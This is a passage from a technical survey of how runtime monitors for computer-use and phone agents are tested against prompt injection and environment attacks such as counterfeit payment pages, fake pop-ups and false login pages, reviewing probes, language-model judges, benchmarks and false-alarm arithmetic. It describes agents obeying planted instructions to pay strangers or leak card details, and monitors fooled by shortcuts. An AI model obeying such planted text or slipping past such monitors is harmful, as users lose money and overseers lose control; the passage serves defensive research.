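A successful prompt injection may change what the agent writes. For example, the agent may start to explain why it must contact a stranger. On a convincing counterfeit page, the agent would write the same things as it would on the real one, so ProjGuard could not distinguish the two pages.

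#### Language models that judge runs

A general language model can also read the record of a run and judge whether it is harmful. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such monitors on agents whose users openly asked for harm. Its 52 tasks include disabling a firewall and installing a hidden administrator account. The monitor judged the run at every step, and one flag was enough to label the whole task malicious.

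The monitors' accuracy averaged 77 percent and ranged from 58 to 87 percent across combinations of agent and monitor. Because every task was malicious, these figures are detection rates and don't measure how well the monitors separate harmful tasks from harmless ones. They did much better on a second set of 52 common malicious requests, such as writing fake news, where a single answer usually revealed the harm.

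Monitors often needed more context than the commands themselves to judge an action. In one task, the agent secretly gathered a user's pictures for later theft. A monitor that received only the commands classified them as harmless, because they created a folder and copied image files into it. When it also received the task and the agent's reasoning, it identified the theft. More context could also mislead a monitor. One monitor correctly flagged an attempt to overheat a processor, but classified it as a legitimate stress test after receiving the agent's reasoning.

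Summarising each interaction and then combining the summaries into a report improved performance by up to 13 percent. DeAction also benefited from summaries, so two quite different tests suggest that monitors work better with a summary of a run than with its raw record. However, the model that writes the summary may read text planted by an attacker, which gives the attacker another component to influence.

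These results don't transfer directly to attacks on honest users. In the misuse setting, monitors missed about a quarter of the tasks even though the user's request was itself evidence of harm. An honest user's request contains no such evidence, but the monitor can trust it and look for actions that depart from it. This helps against many prompt injections, but less against environment attacks, in which the agent appears to do exactly what the user asked.

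#### Activation probes

A probe looks for signs of danger inside the agent's model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of these numbers as input. In the simplest kind, the activations $h$ from one layer give the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}.$$

To build a linear probe, researchers run the model on cases they have labelled safe or unsafe and record the activations at a chosen point, such as just before the model proposes an action. They then choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate the two groups. At run time, the system copies the activations as the model produces them, calculates $p$, and raises an alarm if $p$ exceeds a threshold.

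Running the probe adds almost no delay because the model produces the activations anyway. But the monitor needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for commercial models such as Claude or GPT. Retraining the model changes its activations, so the developer may have to refit the probe.

The labels determine what the probe can learn. If the unsafe cases are runs in which the agent followed a planted instruction, the probe may learn to detect when the model is following instructions from a page. It may instead learn an accidental difference between the safe and unsafe cases, which is a common flaw in probe evaluations.

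A probe can detect only what affects the model's activations, so it cannot catch a counterfeit page that gives the model the same input as the genuine one. It could still help if the input contains a clue, such as an odd web address, that the model represents internally but does not act on. In OS-Blind, Claude Opus 4.5 similarly did not act on what it had recognized about the gambling site.

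## Testing monitors against prompt injection

Anyone who tests a probe or other monitor must first decide which cases count as attacked, because the same monitor can score very differently under different definitions. A researcher can label a step as attacked because planted text is on the screen, because the agent obeys that text, or because the proposed action advances the attacker's goal. WAInjectBench and BrowseSafe++ label the presence of planted text, while the largest group of misaligned actions in MisActBench is actions that obey it.

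### One run, three scores

Suppose the agent takes ten steps to pay the electricity bill, and the stranger's message is on the screen at steps 4, 5 and 6. The agent copies the stranger's account number at step 6. It opens the bank's new-payee form at step 8, saves the stranger as a payee at step 9, and sends the money at step 10. The monitor checks only the current screen for planted instructions, and flags steps 4, 5 and 6.

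| What the label marks | Attacked steps | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text is on the screen | 4, 5, 6 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| The agent obeys the text | 6, 8, 9, 10 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| The action advances the attacker's goal | 9, 10 | 0 of 2 (0%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The last row counts only actions that change something outside the agent, so copying a number and opening a form are harmless under that label. A monitor with a detection rate of zero in that row can still be useful. If its first flag ended the run at step 4, no money would move. But stopping there would also end every run in which the agent read the message and ignored it.

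Tests of probes usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case gets a higher score $s^+$ than the score $s^-$ of a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-).$$

An AUC of 1 means that every attacked case scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is chance.

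In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) found the same kind of split in AgentDojo runs by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One probe, trained to separate unsafe runs from all others, had mostly learned to detect the planted text. It separated clean runs from runs in which the agent read an injection and ignored it with an AUC of 1.000. Its AUC was only 0.629 when separating the 141 runs in which the agent obeyed an injection from the 99 in which it read one and did not obey.

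A logistic probe worked better when trained only on runs that contained an injection. It could then predict whether the agent would obey the injection before the agent acted, with an AUC of 0.853. A simple classifier that counted words in the visible text reached 0.855, so access to the model's activations gave no advantage on this task. The effect of training on both clean and injected runs varied by model. With Mistral-7B, the probe learned to predict obedience but tended to score clean runs higher than runs where the agent ignored the injection.

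A test also needs to define when an agent has obeyed an injection. AgentDojo's official check counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal in full. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) instead counts any state-changing call that carries one of the attacker's identifiers, such as an account number. If the agent sent money to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line, the user would still lose the money, but the transfer would count only under the second definition.

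### Judging each consequential action

*Blocking at the Boundary* uses the label that is closest to what a monitor must decide just before an action. Each test case, called an audit unit, combines the three things that the monitor receives:

$$U = (I, \tau, a).$$

The initial context $I$ includes the user's task, loaded skills and memory, and the agent's tools and permissions. The trajectory $\tau$ leaves out the agent's private reasoning because systems record it inconsistently. The pending action is $a$. The benchmark includes an action only if it could affect another system or person, change something that lasts beyond the run, or deliver a result, so an action that only reads a file does not qualify.

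The researchers paired each of their 479 attacked runs with a clean run of the same task, which gave 3,112 actions to audit. The monitor should pass all 1,501 actions from the clean runs. Of the 1,611 actions from attacked runs, it should block 1,140 and pass the other 471. Even a monitor that correctly identified every attacked run would therefore be wrong about 29 percent of the actions in those runs if it blocked them all. The researchers labeled each action as one to block or pass using evidence that the monitor never receives, including the attacker's plan, the paired run and everything that happened after the action.

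They tested four monitors. Their own monitor, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), applies the paper's distinction between supplying a value and steering a decision. In the earlier refund case, PAA lets the agent copy an amount from the planted summary, but not issue another refund because of the summary's false claim. VIGIL compares an action with the user's stated intent, ARGUS traces what supports the action, and AgentDoG is a small model trained to recognise risky actions. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

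| Monitor | Model | Claude Code runs | Codex runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% / 6.0% | 86.0% / 7.7% |
| PAA | GPT-5.5 | 88.9% / 21.9% | 67.9% / 14.0% |
| ARGUS | Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.1% / 32.5% | 47.3% / 15.8% |
| ARGUS | GPT-5.5 | 52.6% / 43.3% | 55.0% / 30.6% |
| VIGIL | Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.4% / 14.1% | 30.7% / 22.6% |
| VIGIL | GPT-5.5 | 19.6% / 14.4% | 15.1% / 11.8% |
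| AgentDoG | Its own | 40.1% / 40.9% | 31.9% / 27.2% |

AgentDoG did about as well as guessing, though its input limit cut off part of many cases. ARGUS did much worse than its results on AgentLure suggest, partly because ARGUS and VIGIL give no verdict on final messages, and the benchmark treats a missing verdict as permission to proceed. On tool calls alone, ARGUS with Claude Sonnet 5 detected 75.4 percent of harmful actions in the Claude Code runs, but it also blocked 48.1 percent of harmless ones. With GPT-5.5 on Codex tool calls, ARGUS even detected more harmful actions than PAA (90.4 percent versus 77.3 percent), but it had more than twice as many false alarms.

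The researchers also tried blocking any action that draws on text an attacker could have written. This rule blocked between 84 and 100 percent of harmless actions, because agents need such text for ordinary work.

PAA's performance varied widely between kinds of work, which its overall rates don't show. It caught only 33 to 78 percent of harmful actions in code review, sometimes because it failed to connect a final message with a corrupted report earlier in the run. In one group of office tasks, the user had forbidden the agent to create files, but the agent's skills required it to write one. No injection caused this conflict, so the benchmark labels all 91 affected actions as ones that should pass. PAA blocked 86 of them with GPT-5.5 and 31 with Claude Sonnet 5. The benchmark counts these blocks as false alarms, although some users would welcome them.

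### Good scores for the wrong reason

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) looked for accidental differences between attacked and harmless cases that a probe could exploit in a test of a computer-use agent. They took 80 recorded runs from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, and planted an instruction at one step of each, in a visible banner, the page's code, or the output of a tool. They applied a linear probe to the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that processes images and text. They labelled each case by whether it contained the planted instruction, regardless of whether the model would have obeyed it.

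The probe's AUC for visible banners was 0.998. Comparing each attacked step only with the same step of the clean run gave an AUC of 0.997, so position in the run did not explain the result.

The probe had to meet five acceptance criteria, which were set before it was trained on real data. One required its AUC for separating attacks from clean pages to be at least 0.20 higher than its AUC for separating harmless banners from clean pages. The probe passed with a difference of 0.46. But the harmless banners differed from the attacks in colour, length and style as well as in meaning, which made the two easy to tell apart.

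The researchers therefore added stricter comparisons afterwards. They placed new banners on the same screenshots, with the same position, shape, colour and font as the attacks, and changed only the content.

| Banner | AUC against clean steps | AUC of the real attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 0.998 | Not applicable |
| Scrambled letters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
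| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe did not distinguish a malicious instruction from scrambled text in the same kind of banner, so its near-perfect score is poor evidence that it detects malicious content. Its scores may partly reflect meaning, because the real attack scored higher than the matching harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, but those pairs used only five harmless instructions. The comparison with scrambled text had only 20 test runs and a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.327 to 0.647, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

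The probe did worse on instructions in page code and tool output, with AUCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier that used only four numbers, without text or activations, reached 1.000 on both. One of those numbers was how much longer the model's input was than with the clean copy, which is always zero for a clean page and positive for a page with added text. This classifier would be useless in practice because a deployed monitor has no clean copy to compare with, but its perfect score shows that the test did not require understanding the instruction.

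#### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found similar shortcuts in six open models that work through text. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model. In the usual test, the attacked cases are moments just after the agent has read an injection, and the harmless cases are other moments from the same runs. A classifier given only seven numbers, which described position in the conversation and text lengths, had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00.

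For a harder test, the researchers built several versions of the same point in a task. A **clean twin** comes from a run without the attack. A **look-alike** keeps the attack's formatting, including the claim to be an important message from the user, but replaces the malicious request with a harmless notice about a meeting. A third version contains an ordinary instruction to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. A fourth keeps the malicious request but removes the attack's formatting, and the monitor should still flag it.

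They then trained new probes, including clean twins and look-alikes among the harmless examples. The table gives median percentages for the six models, first for applications that appeared in training and then for new ones.

| Cases flagged | Usual training, familiar | With matched cases, familiar | Usual training, new | With matched cases, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
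| Look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Ordinary instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Successful attacks, at a fixed false-alarm budget | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

The first four rows use the probe's default threshold. For the last row, the researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1 percent of normal tool outputs in the training applications, then counted only attacks that the agent had fallen for.

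Matched cases greatly reduced false alarms, but they account for little of the improvement from 79 to 95 percent in the last row. The new probes also used a different classifier, which reached 91 percent with the usual training data. In new applications, the probes trained on matched cases missed many attacks that lacked familiar formatting. When the researchers instead set the threshold on normal traffic from the new application, the usual probe caught more successful attacks, 87 percent against 74 percent.

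A false alarm from such a probe need not interrupt the user, since the system can send the suspicious text to a slower second check, but these checks take time. At the default threshold, the usual probe would send about 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check, compared with about 74,000 for the probe trained on matched cases. At one second per check, the second checks would take about 88 hours for the usual probe and 21 hours for the other.

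### False alarms when attacks are rare

Like MisActBench, these experiments contain far more attacks than most users will meet. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 10 are attacked, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The expected numbers of flags are

$$10 \times 0.90 = 9 \text{ correct} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 100 \text{ false}.$$

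About eleven in every twelve flags would be false. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would hardly help, because it would add only one correct flag.

If every flag stops the agent, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step also interrupts a large share of runs. In a clean run of 50 steps with independent errors, the probability of at least one false alarm is

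$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{50} \approx 39.5\%.$$

To interrupt only 1 percent of 50-step runs by mistake, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02 percent per step. False alarms are often related, since a harmless page that triggers one may trigger another at the next step. At a rate of 1 percent per step, the share of interrupted runs could therefore be anywhere from 1 percent, if all the false alarms fell in the same 1 percent of runs, to 50 percent, if no run had more than one.

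A monitor can raise fewer false alarms by judging fewer steps. The runs in *Blocking at the Boundary* average about 25 tool calls, but the clean ones contain only about three consequential actions each. If the monitor judged only those actions, with independent errors and a 1 percent false-alarm rate per action, it would interrupt about 3 percent of clean runs. PAA's actual rate per action was higher. With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA interrupted 5 to 7 percent of the clean runs that contained an action with an outside or lasting effect. It also withheld the finished result in 8 to 14 percent of all clean runs.

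### From a score to an alarm

A probe produces a score, but an operator needs a threshold at which the system raises an alarm. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many whose false alarm rate would be far too high. If 6 percent of harmless cases score higher than every attack and the other 94 percent score lower, the AUC is 0.94. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 5 percent of harmless cases must set the threshold above every attack's score, so the monitor detects no attacks.

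In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) had an agent attempt each attacked AgentDojo task ten times and used probes to predict which attempts would carry out the attack. One probe had an AUC of 0.922, but with a threshold chosen to keep false alarms within 5 percent of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once.

The budget in this experiment applies to the whole case, so an alarm on any safe attempt uses it up. This makes sense for a system that retries tasks, but the results would be different for a system that makes only one attempt. Gao also planned to have at least 40 cases with a successful attack but had only 38.

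Choosing a threshold takes more harmless data than one might expect. The simplest cautious method is to place it at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. To be confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, the operator needs

$$(1 - \alpha)^m \le \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1 - \alpha)}.$$

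At 95 percent confidence, a 5 percent budget requires 59 harmless cases and a 1 percent budget requires 299. Repeated attempts at one task do not count as separate cases because they are likely to produce similar scores.

Gao also tested a probe for predicting failed tasks on a customer-management website. There were only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the alarm threshold, so the procedure didn't set one. The monitor's false-alarm rate was zero only because it never raised an alarm.

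Even with enough harmless data, a monitor can exceed its false-alarm budget if later cases differ from those used to set the threshold. On AgentDojo, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set a threshold for a false-alarm budget of 10 percent. On the test cases, the false-alarm rate was 18.7 percent for the main probe and 20.0 percent for a version that also used visible text. If the two sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate of at least 18.7 percent would have been about 0.2 percent. An operator therefore needs to keep measuring false alarms after deployment, especially when the agent starts using a new application.

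Gao also found that a higher AUC can come with a lower detection rate at a fixed budget. In a test of predicting whether a model would refuse a request, a different training objective lowered the AUC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the detection rate from 77.8 to 81.1 percent under a 10 percent budget. The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt for a 5 percent budget made detection worse.

### Replayed and live runs

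Most of the results above come from replay, in which a monitor judges recorded steps and its verdicts do not affect the run. Replay needs few resources and gives every monitor the same cases. But if a monitor would have blocked step 6, the recorded steps 7 to 10 might never have happened. This limit was extreme in the replay used by Li and colleagues, which supplied the recorded correct action at each step whatever the model proposed, so a planted instruction could not affect later steps.

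A partial remedy is to replay a run only up to the monitor's first block. With Claude Sonnet 5, the first action PAA blocked was harmful in 87.5 percent of attacked Claude Code runs and 88.7 percent of attacked Codex runs, and harmless in about 5 percent. These figures measure how often PAA would have stepped in at a suitable point, but not whether the agent would then have finished the user's task, given up, or tried to reach the attacker's goal by another route.

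Live tests sometimes show that a monitor's interventions make an agent perform worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested models that predict when an agent is about to fail and then intervene, in settings without an attacker. On HotPotQA questions, which agents answered correctly 57 to 70 percent of the time without intervention, intervening never improved the results, and it lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, by 25 to 30 percentage points. Interventions did help on household tasks that an agent otherwise completed only about 11 percent of the time.

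Simple arithmetic explains the difference. If a share $p$ of runs would fail, and intervening rescues a share $r$ of those but spoils a share $d$ of the rest, the success rate rises only if

$$p\,r > (1 - p)\,d.$$

Suppose 10 percent of runs would fail without a monitor, and the monitor prevents half of those failures but causes 10 percent of the otherwise successful runs to fail. It then saves 5 percent of all runs and ruins 9 percent. A test made up entirely of attacked runs would miss this harm, because so few of those runs would have succeeded without the monitor. The comparison also counts all failures equally, though a user may gladly accept several interrupted errands to prevent one theft.

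The number of interventions can matter as much as their quality. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a controller that chose better actions in offline tests lowered the agent's overall score when it intervened throughout a run. The same controller raised the score when a rule limited how often it could intervene.

Some test designs combine replay with live runs. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the environment to the state just before a chosen step, replaces the action, and lets the agent continue. For comparison, it also restores the same state and repeats the original action. Without this second run, a tester could mistake ordinary variation in the agent's choices for an effect of the replacement. The method needs an environment that responds identically each time, so it suits a simulated bank better than a public website. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) instead decides at random whether to intervene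 at each eligible point, then compares the outcomes.

The results of a live test also depend on the agent. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which tests a monitor for data-protection rules, uses an agent that does not refuse improper requests, so that the agent's refusals are not counted as the monitor's successes. Such an agent is best for measuring what the monitor contributes, but a user's actual risk depends on the agent they will use. With any agent, results on fixed attacks do not establish how a monitor would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

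Testers should report both attack success rate and task completion. A monitor that stopped every run at the first step would have an attack success rate of zero, but the agent would complete no tasks. Task completion alone is just as misleading, since most of the attacked runs in *Blocking at the Boundary* still produced what the user had asked for. Contreras and colleagues report both measures for ProjGuard, and Ning and colleagues do the same for DeAction.

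Separate averages for task completion and attack success don't show how often both happen in the same run. If 60 percent of attacked runs complete the user's task and 10 percent achieve the attacker's goal, the share that completes the task without achieving the attacker's goal could be anywhere from 50 to 60 percent. The tester could find the exact share by checking both goals in each run, using scripts like those RedTeamCUA uses to check the attacker's goal. The tester should also report task completion for clean runs, where any drop comes from false alarms and delays.

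## Testing monitors against environment attacks

To test a monitor against an environment attack, the tester has to define a forbidden event, a safe way to finish the task, and a genuine counterpart of the fake site or dialog. Unlike a prompt injection, a fake payment page may contain no planted instruction that identifies the case as an attack. Entering card details there also looks the same as paying the bill on the genuine page.

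A **forbidden event** is an action that the agent must not take in a particular state, such as entering card details while the browser is at the attacker's address. The definition has to include the state because the same action is correct at the supplier's address. The definition also determines how early a monitor must act. If only submitting the form counts, the monitor can let the agent fill it in first, but if typing counts, it has to act before the agent enters the first digit.

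The agent has a safe way to finish if it can reach the supplier's real site and the site works in the test. Otherwise, a monitor that ends the run would score the same as one that sends the agent to the right address.

The genuine counterpart uses the same request and an identical-looking page that belongs to the supplier. Suppose a tester runs the electricity task 100 times with the counterfeit page and 100 times with the genuine one, in matched pairs. The table gives invented results for three monitors.

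| Monitor | Counterfeit runs blocked | Genuine runs blocked | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks every payment | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Blocks half of all payments at random | 50 | 50 | About 25 |
| Compares the address with an old bill | 95 | 4 | 91 to 95 |

If a test included only attacks, a monitor that blocks every payment would get a perfect score, with a detection rate of 100 percent and an attack success rate of zero. Adding genuine runs shows that this monitor is useless, because it blocks legitimate payments too.

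The last column counts a pair as correct only if the monitor blocks the counterfeit run and allows the genuine one. If a monitor has the same view in both runs and independently blocks each with probability $r$, its chance of judging the pair correctly is

$$r(1-r) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

A pair score well above 25 percent is therefore evidence that the monitor uses some difference between the two runs. It may still be the wrong difference, such as a misspelled heading the tester left on the counterfeit page.

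### Paired tasks

CredLeakBench pairs phishing logins with legitimate ones in this way. *Beyond Task Completion* describes a more general method. It starts with an ordinary desktop task and a program that checks whether the agent has completed it, then adds one hazard without changing the user's goal or the completion check. It uses only tasks that the agent can still finish without touching the hazard.

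There are five kinds of hazard:

| Hazard | Forbidden event | Safe continuation |
|---|---|---|
| False pop-up | A click inside the dialog or on its target | Ignore it and use the application underneath |
| Misleading text on the screen | A click on the text or its target | Ignore it and continue |
| Phishing page | A click or text entry in the page while the phishing domain is active | Type the official address into the address bar |
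| Credential injection | Typing into the account or password area of an unrelated login page, or submitting its form | Close or bypass the page |
| Malicious note | Triggering a simulated destructive tool or writing a dangerous command | Carry out only the authorized part of the note |

The phishing page is the clearest environment attack of the five. The misleading text and the notes contain instructions, so they are closer to prompt injection. The pop-ups can be environment attacks, prompt injection or both.

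In the credential injection tasks, the researchers supply made-up login details that the task doesn't require and open a local login page before the agent's first action. If the agent types into the page, the test can record the misuse without endangering a real account. But the details arrive with the user's instruction, so a monitor that reads the task could catch the misuse by matching what the agent types against them. The login page is also unrelated to the task, so a monitor that checks whether actions serve the task could catch it without knowing who owns the page.

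A detector checks for a forbidden event at every step, because the final state can hide one. An agent might enter a password on a false page, return to the real site and finish normally. If $H$ is the set of forbidden events, $s_t$ the state at step $t$ and $T$ the number of steps, the safety score is

$$r_s = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[(s_t, a_t) \notin H\right],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the step is safe and 0 if it is forbidden. A single forbidden event makes the whole product zero. The total reward is $r = r_c\,r_s$, where $r_c$ measures task completion from 0 to 1.

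The paper uses these tasks to train agents and doesn't test monitors. Its scoring could still be useful for testing a monitor together with an agent, because an agent gets no credit for avoiding a hazard by abandoning the task. But the product of completion and safety is too coarse to use alone. If the monitor ends the run before the agent enters any card details, completion is 0 and safety is 1. If the agent pays the attacker and then the real bill, completion is 1 and safety is 0. The product is zero in both cases, though the user would much prefer an unpaid bill to a stolen card.

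The training results also show why attack success alone is not enough to judge a defense. A model trained on ordinary tasks, safe continuations and 81 examples of refusal avoided 66.3 percent of the attacks in OS-Blind. A model trained for the same number of steps without the refusals avoided only 13.0 percent. OS-Blind's score doesn't distinguish a safe continuation from a refusal or an accidental failure, so much of the gain may have come from the model stopping rather than continuing safely.

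The ordinary version of a task isn't always the right counterpart to the attack version. For a phishing task, it contains the official page in place of the imitation, but for a pop-up task it contains no pop-up, so a monitor that flags every pop-up would get every pair right. The tester would also need a genuine dialog that the agent should answer, such as a notice that the session has expired.

The pop-ups are also limited as a test of monitors because the researchers draw them onto the agent's screenshot without changing the application underneath. A monitor that takes its own screenshot would get an image without the pop-up and could detect the attack by comparing the two images. That comparison would not reveal a fake dialog on a real web page, because the dialog would appear in both.

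### Intention and completion

*RiOSWorld*, by Yang, Shao and colleagues, scores an agent's intention to pursue a risky goal separately from its completion of that goal, much as *RedTeamCUA* separates attempts from successes. The benchmark has 492 risky tasks on a virtual desktop. The risk comes from the environment in 254 of them and from the user's request in the other 238. Some hazards appear partway through a run, so a monitor can't rely on a check at the start.

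Rules check the state of the machine to determine completion, for example whether the agent clicked a certain area or downloaded a certain file. GPT-4o judges intention from the agent's reasoning and actions. A whole run counts as risky if any step is risky. The table gives the average for ten models, the newest from 2025.

| Environmental risk | Tasks | Intention | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
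| Phishing websites | 56 | 99.2% | 83.7% |
| Phishing e-mails | 32 | 95.8% | 41.0% |
| Pop-ups and advertisements | 50 | 90.3% | 57.2% |
| Misleading text | 50 | 89.8% | 88.9% |
| False login pages | 33 | 84.9% | 20.5% |
| reCAPTCHA checks | 33 | 74.6% | 37.5% |

The reCAPTCHA checks, which ask visitors to prove they are human, are real Google checks. They test whether the agent tries to pass one without the user's permission, so they are not environment attacks in the sense used here.

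A monitor has to stop the agent before completion, so it needs to recognise intention. Suppose a monitor stops every run with a false login page at the first sign of intention, and every completed run shows such a sign. Of 100 average runs, it would stop about 85, of which only about 20 would have ended in completion. If the tester counted only completed harm as an attack, the monitor's precision would be

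$$\frac{20.5}{84.9} \approx 24\%.$$

Most of the monitor's flags would count as false alarms because the agents were not capable enough to finish what they started. With a more capable agent, the same flags might prevent real losses.

When a monitor is scored by intention, the definition of intention can be too broad. For pop-ups, the judge's instructions count clicking the X to close the window as risky intention, so a monitor that let the agent close an advertisement would be scored as missing an attack. The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the score. For GPT-4o on false login pages, the intention rate ranged from about 43 to 82 percent across versions of the instructions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the wording has little effect overall, which is true of the average across categories but not of false login pages.

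An agent can also complete an attack unintentionally. Agents often tried to click the X on a pop-up but hit the advertisement beside it. A monitor that reads only the agent's reasoning would see a sensible plan to close the window. To catch the error, it would have to check which element the proposed click would hit.

All of RiOSWorld's tasks are risky, so a tester can't use them to measure how often a monitor raises false alarms. The tester would have to add genuine login pages, legitimate e-mails and harmless pop-ups.

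### The intervention window

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a monitor of the same name for agents that operate phone apps. The paper labels the harmful action separately from the period in which a monitor may intervene, because a monitor that acts at the first hint of trouble will interrupt harmless work, while one that waits for certainty may act too late.

An action is unsafe only if it produces an effect that violates the user's authorization or a safety policy. Let $t_c$ be the step at which this happens, and $t_e$ the first step that no legitimate reading of the user's request explains. The **intervention window** is

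$$W = \{t_e, \ldots, t_c\}.$$

Before the window, the monitor should allow every action. Inside it, the monitor may allow or block until step $t_c$, when it must block. The window can start only when the evidence available by then shows that the agent has begun a specific unauthorized operation and is enough for the monitor to tell the agent what to correct. Opening an app or reading a suspicious message is not enough to start it.

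Zhang and colleagues introduced the window because earlier labels mixed up risk and harm. In one example from the benchmark MobileRisk, the user asks the agent to clear a cache. The label marks step 7, where the agent taps "Show all items", as the start of the risk, but the agent doesn't confirm any removal until step 28. A monitor trained to block at step 7 would learn to block the agent from viewing a list.

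#### A phishing run

The table applies the rules to an invented run in which the agent pays the electricity bill by phone. It also marks which actions the phishing rule in *Beyond Task Completion* would forbid.

| Step | The agent's action | Decision under the window | Forbidden in *Beyond Task Completion*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the bill, which gives the supplier's web address | Allow | No |
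| 2 | Searches for the supplier | Allow | No |
| 3 | Opens a look-alike site from the results | Allow | No |
| 4 | Taps "Pay a bill" on that site | Allow | Yes |
| 5 | Types the card number | Allow or block | Yes |
| 6 | Types the security code | Allow or block | Yes |
| 7 | Taps "Pay now", which sends the details | Block | Yes |

The window opens at step 5, when the agent is preparing to give the card details to a site whose address differs from the one on the bill. The monitor can then direct it to use the correct address. A monitor that blocks at step 4 would be right under the rule in *Beyond Task Completion* but too early under the window, so its score would depend on the benchmark.

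To block the action at step 5, the monitor needs the address from step 1. MobileGrail keeps only the last three steps in full, here steps 2 to 4, so it also keeps a short written record of what the user authorized and which details the agent has looked up, with their sources. The supplier's address would be among those details. A separate part of the record holds on-screen instructions that the user never authorized, so that the monitor doesn't later treat them as the user's wishes.

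If the site sent every digit to the attacker as the agent typed it, the harm would begin at step 5 and the window would contain only that step. The monitor can't tell from the button labels whether a site does this. Zhang and colleagues allow for similar uncertainty in ordinary apps, where "Share" may act at once and "Delete link" may first ask for confirmation. If an action looks as if it could complete the violation but doesn't, the benchmark accepts either verdict. Their rules treat a label such as "Continue" as a sign that another step will follow, but on a phishing page the attacker writes the labels, and "Continue" may send the card details.

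The window also doesn't remove the same-view limit. If the agent had never opened the bill and the monitor had no other record of the supplier's address, the monitor would have no reason to block early. It would still have to block at step 7, because the test environment records where the details went. It could do so reliably only by also blocking genuine payments that look the same.

#### Results

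Zhang and colleagues built MobileVeto to test monitors on 210 unsafe runs and a harmless counterpart of each. The apps' simulated back ends record the effect of every action, which shows the exact step at which money moved or a file became public. The detection rate below is the share of those steps that the monitor both judged unsafe and blocked. A block is premature if it comes before the window opens. The last column gives the share of harmless runs that the monitor blocked at least once.

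| Monitor | Detection rate | Premature blocks | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.2% | 20.3% | 8.1% |
| MobileGrail, 2 billion parameters | 76.2% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| The same small model before training | 64.5% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| OS-Sentinel, using Kimi-K2.6 | 39.3% | 22.4% | 57.1% |

Training on the window made the small model much better at waiting for a good reason to intervene. It still missed about a fifth of violations and blocked nearly one harmless run in six. Since attacks are rare in ordinary use, most of its interruptions there would be mistaken. Gemini did better on both detection and harmless runs, but it received longer instructions with rules for particular apps. A user would also have to send Gemini every screen, whereas MobileGrail runs on the phone.

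OS-Sentinel, an earlier monitor, did far worse than Kimi-K2.6 alone even though it uses the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to OS-Sentinel's criteria, which respond to signs of risk rather than actual violations. When used alone, Kimi-K2.6 also received longer instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

In a smaller test of 35 pairs, the harmful and harmless actions were identical and only the authorization differed. A version of MobileGrail with its full written record judged 22 pairs correctly. Without the part of the record that covers authorization, it judged only 7 correctly, or 20 percent, which is no better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. That part therefore accounts for most of the monitor's ability to tell the two actions apart.

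These pairs suit unwanted transfers better than phishing pages. The researchers can make a transfer harmless by changing the request so that the user asks for it. For a phishing page, the most useful counterpart would keep the request and change who owns the page. The main results also combine phishing with other violations, so they don't give a detection rate for counterfeit sites.

A live test on GhostEI-Bench, a separate set of 110 phone tasks, gives a little direct evidence. Six phishing forms succeeded without the monitor and none succeeded with it. Fully successful attacks of all kinds fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because the agent could continue after a block. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, since an attack that the monitor interrupts counts as partly successful. Six phishing cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows that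 a monitor can stop such attacks without ending the task.

### Unsafe actions without an attacker

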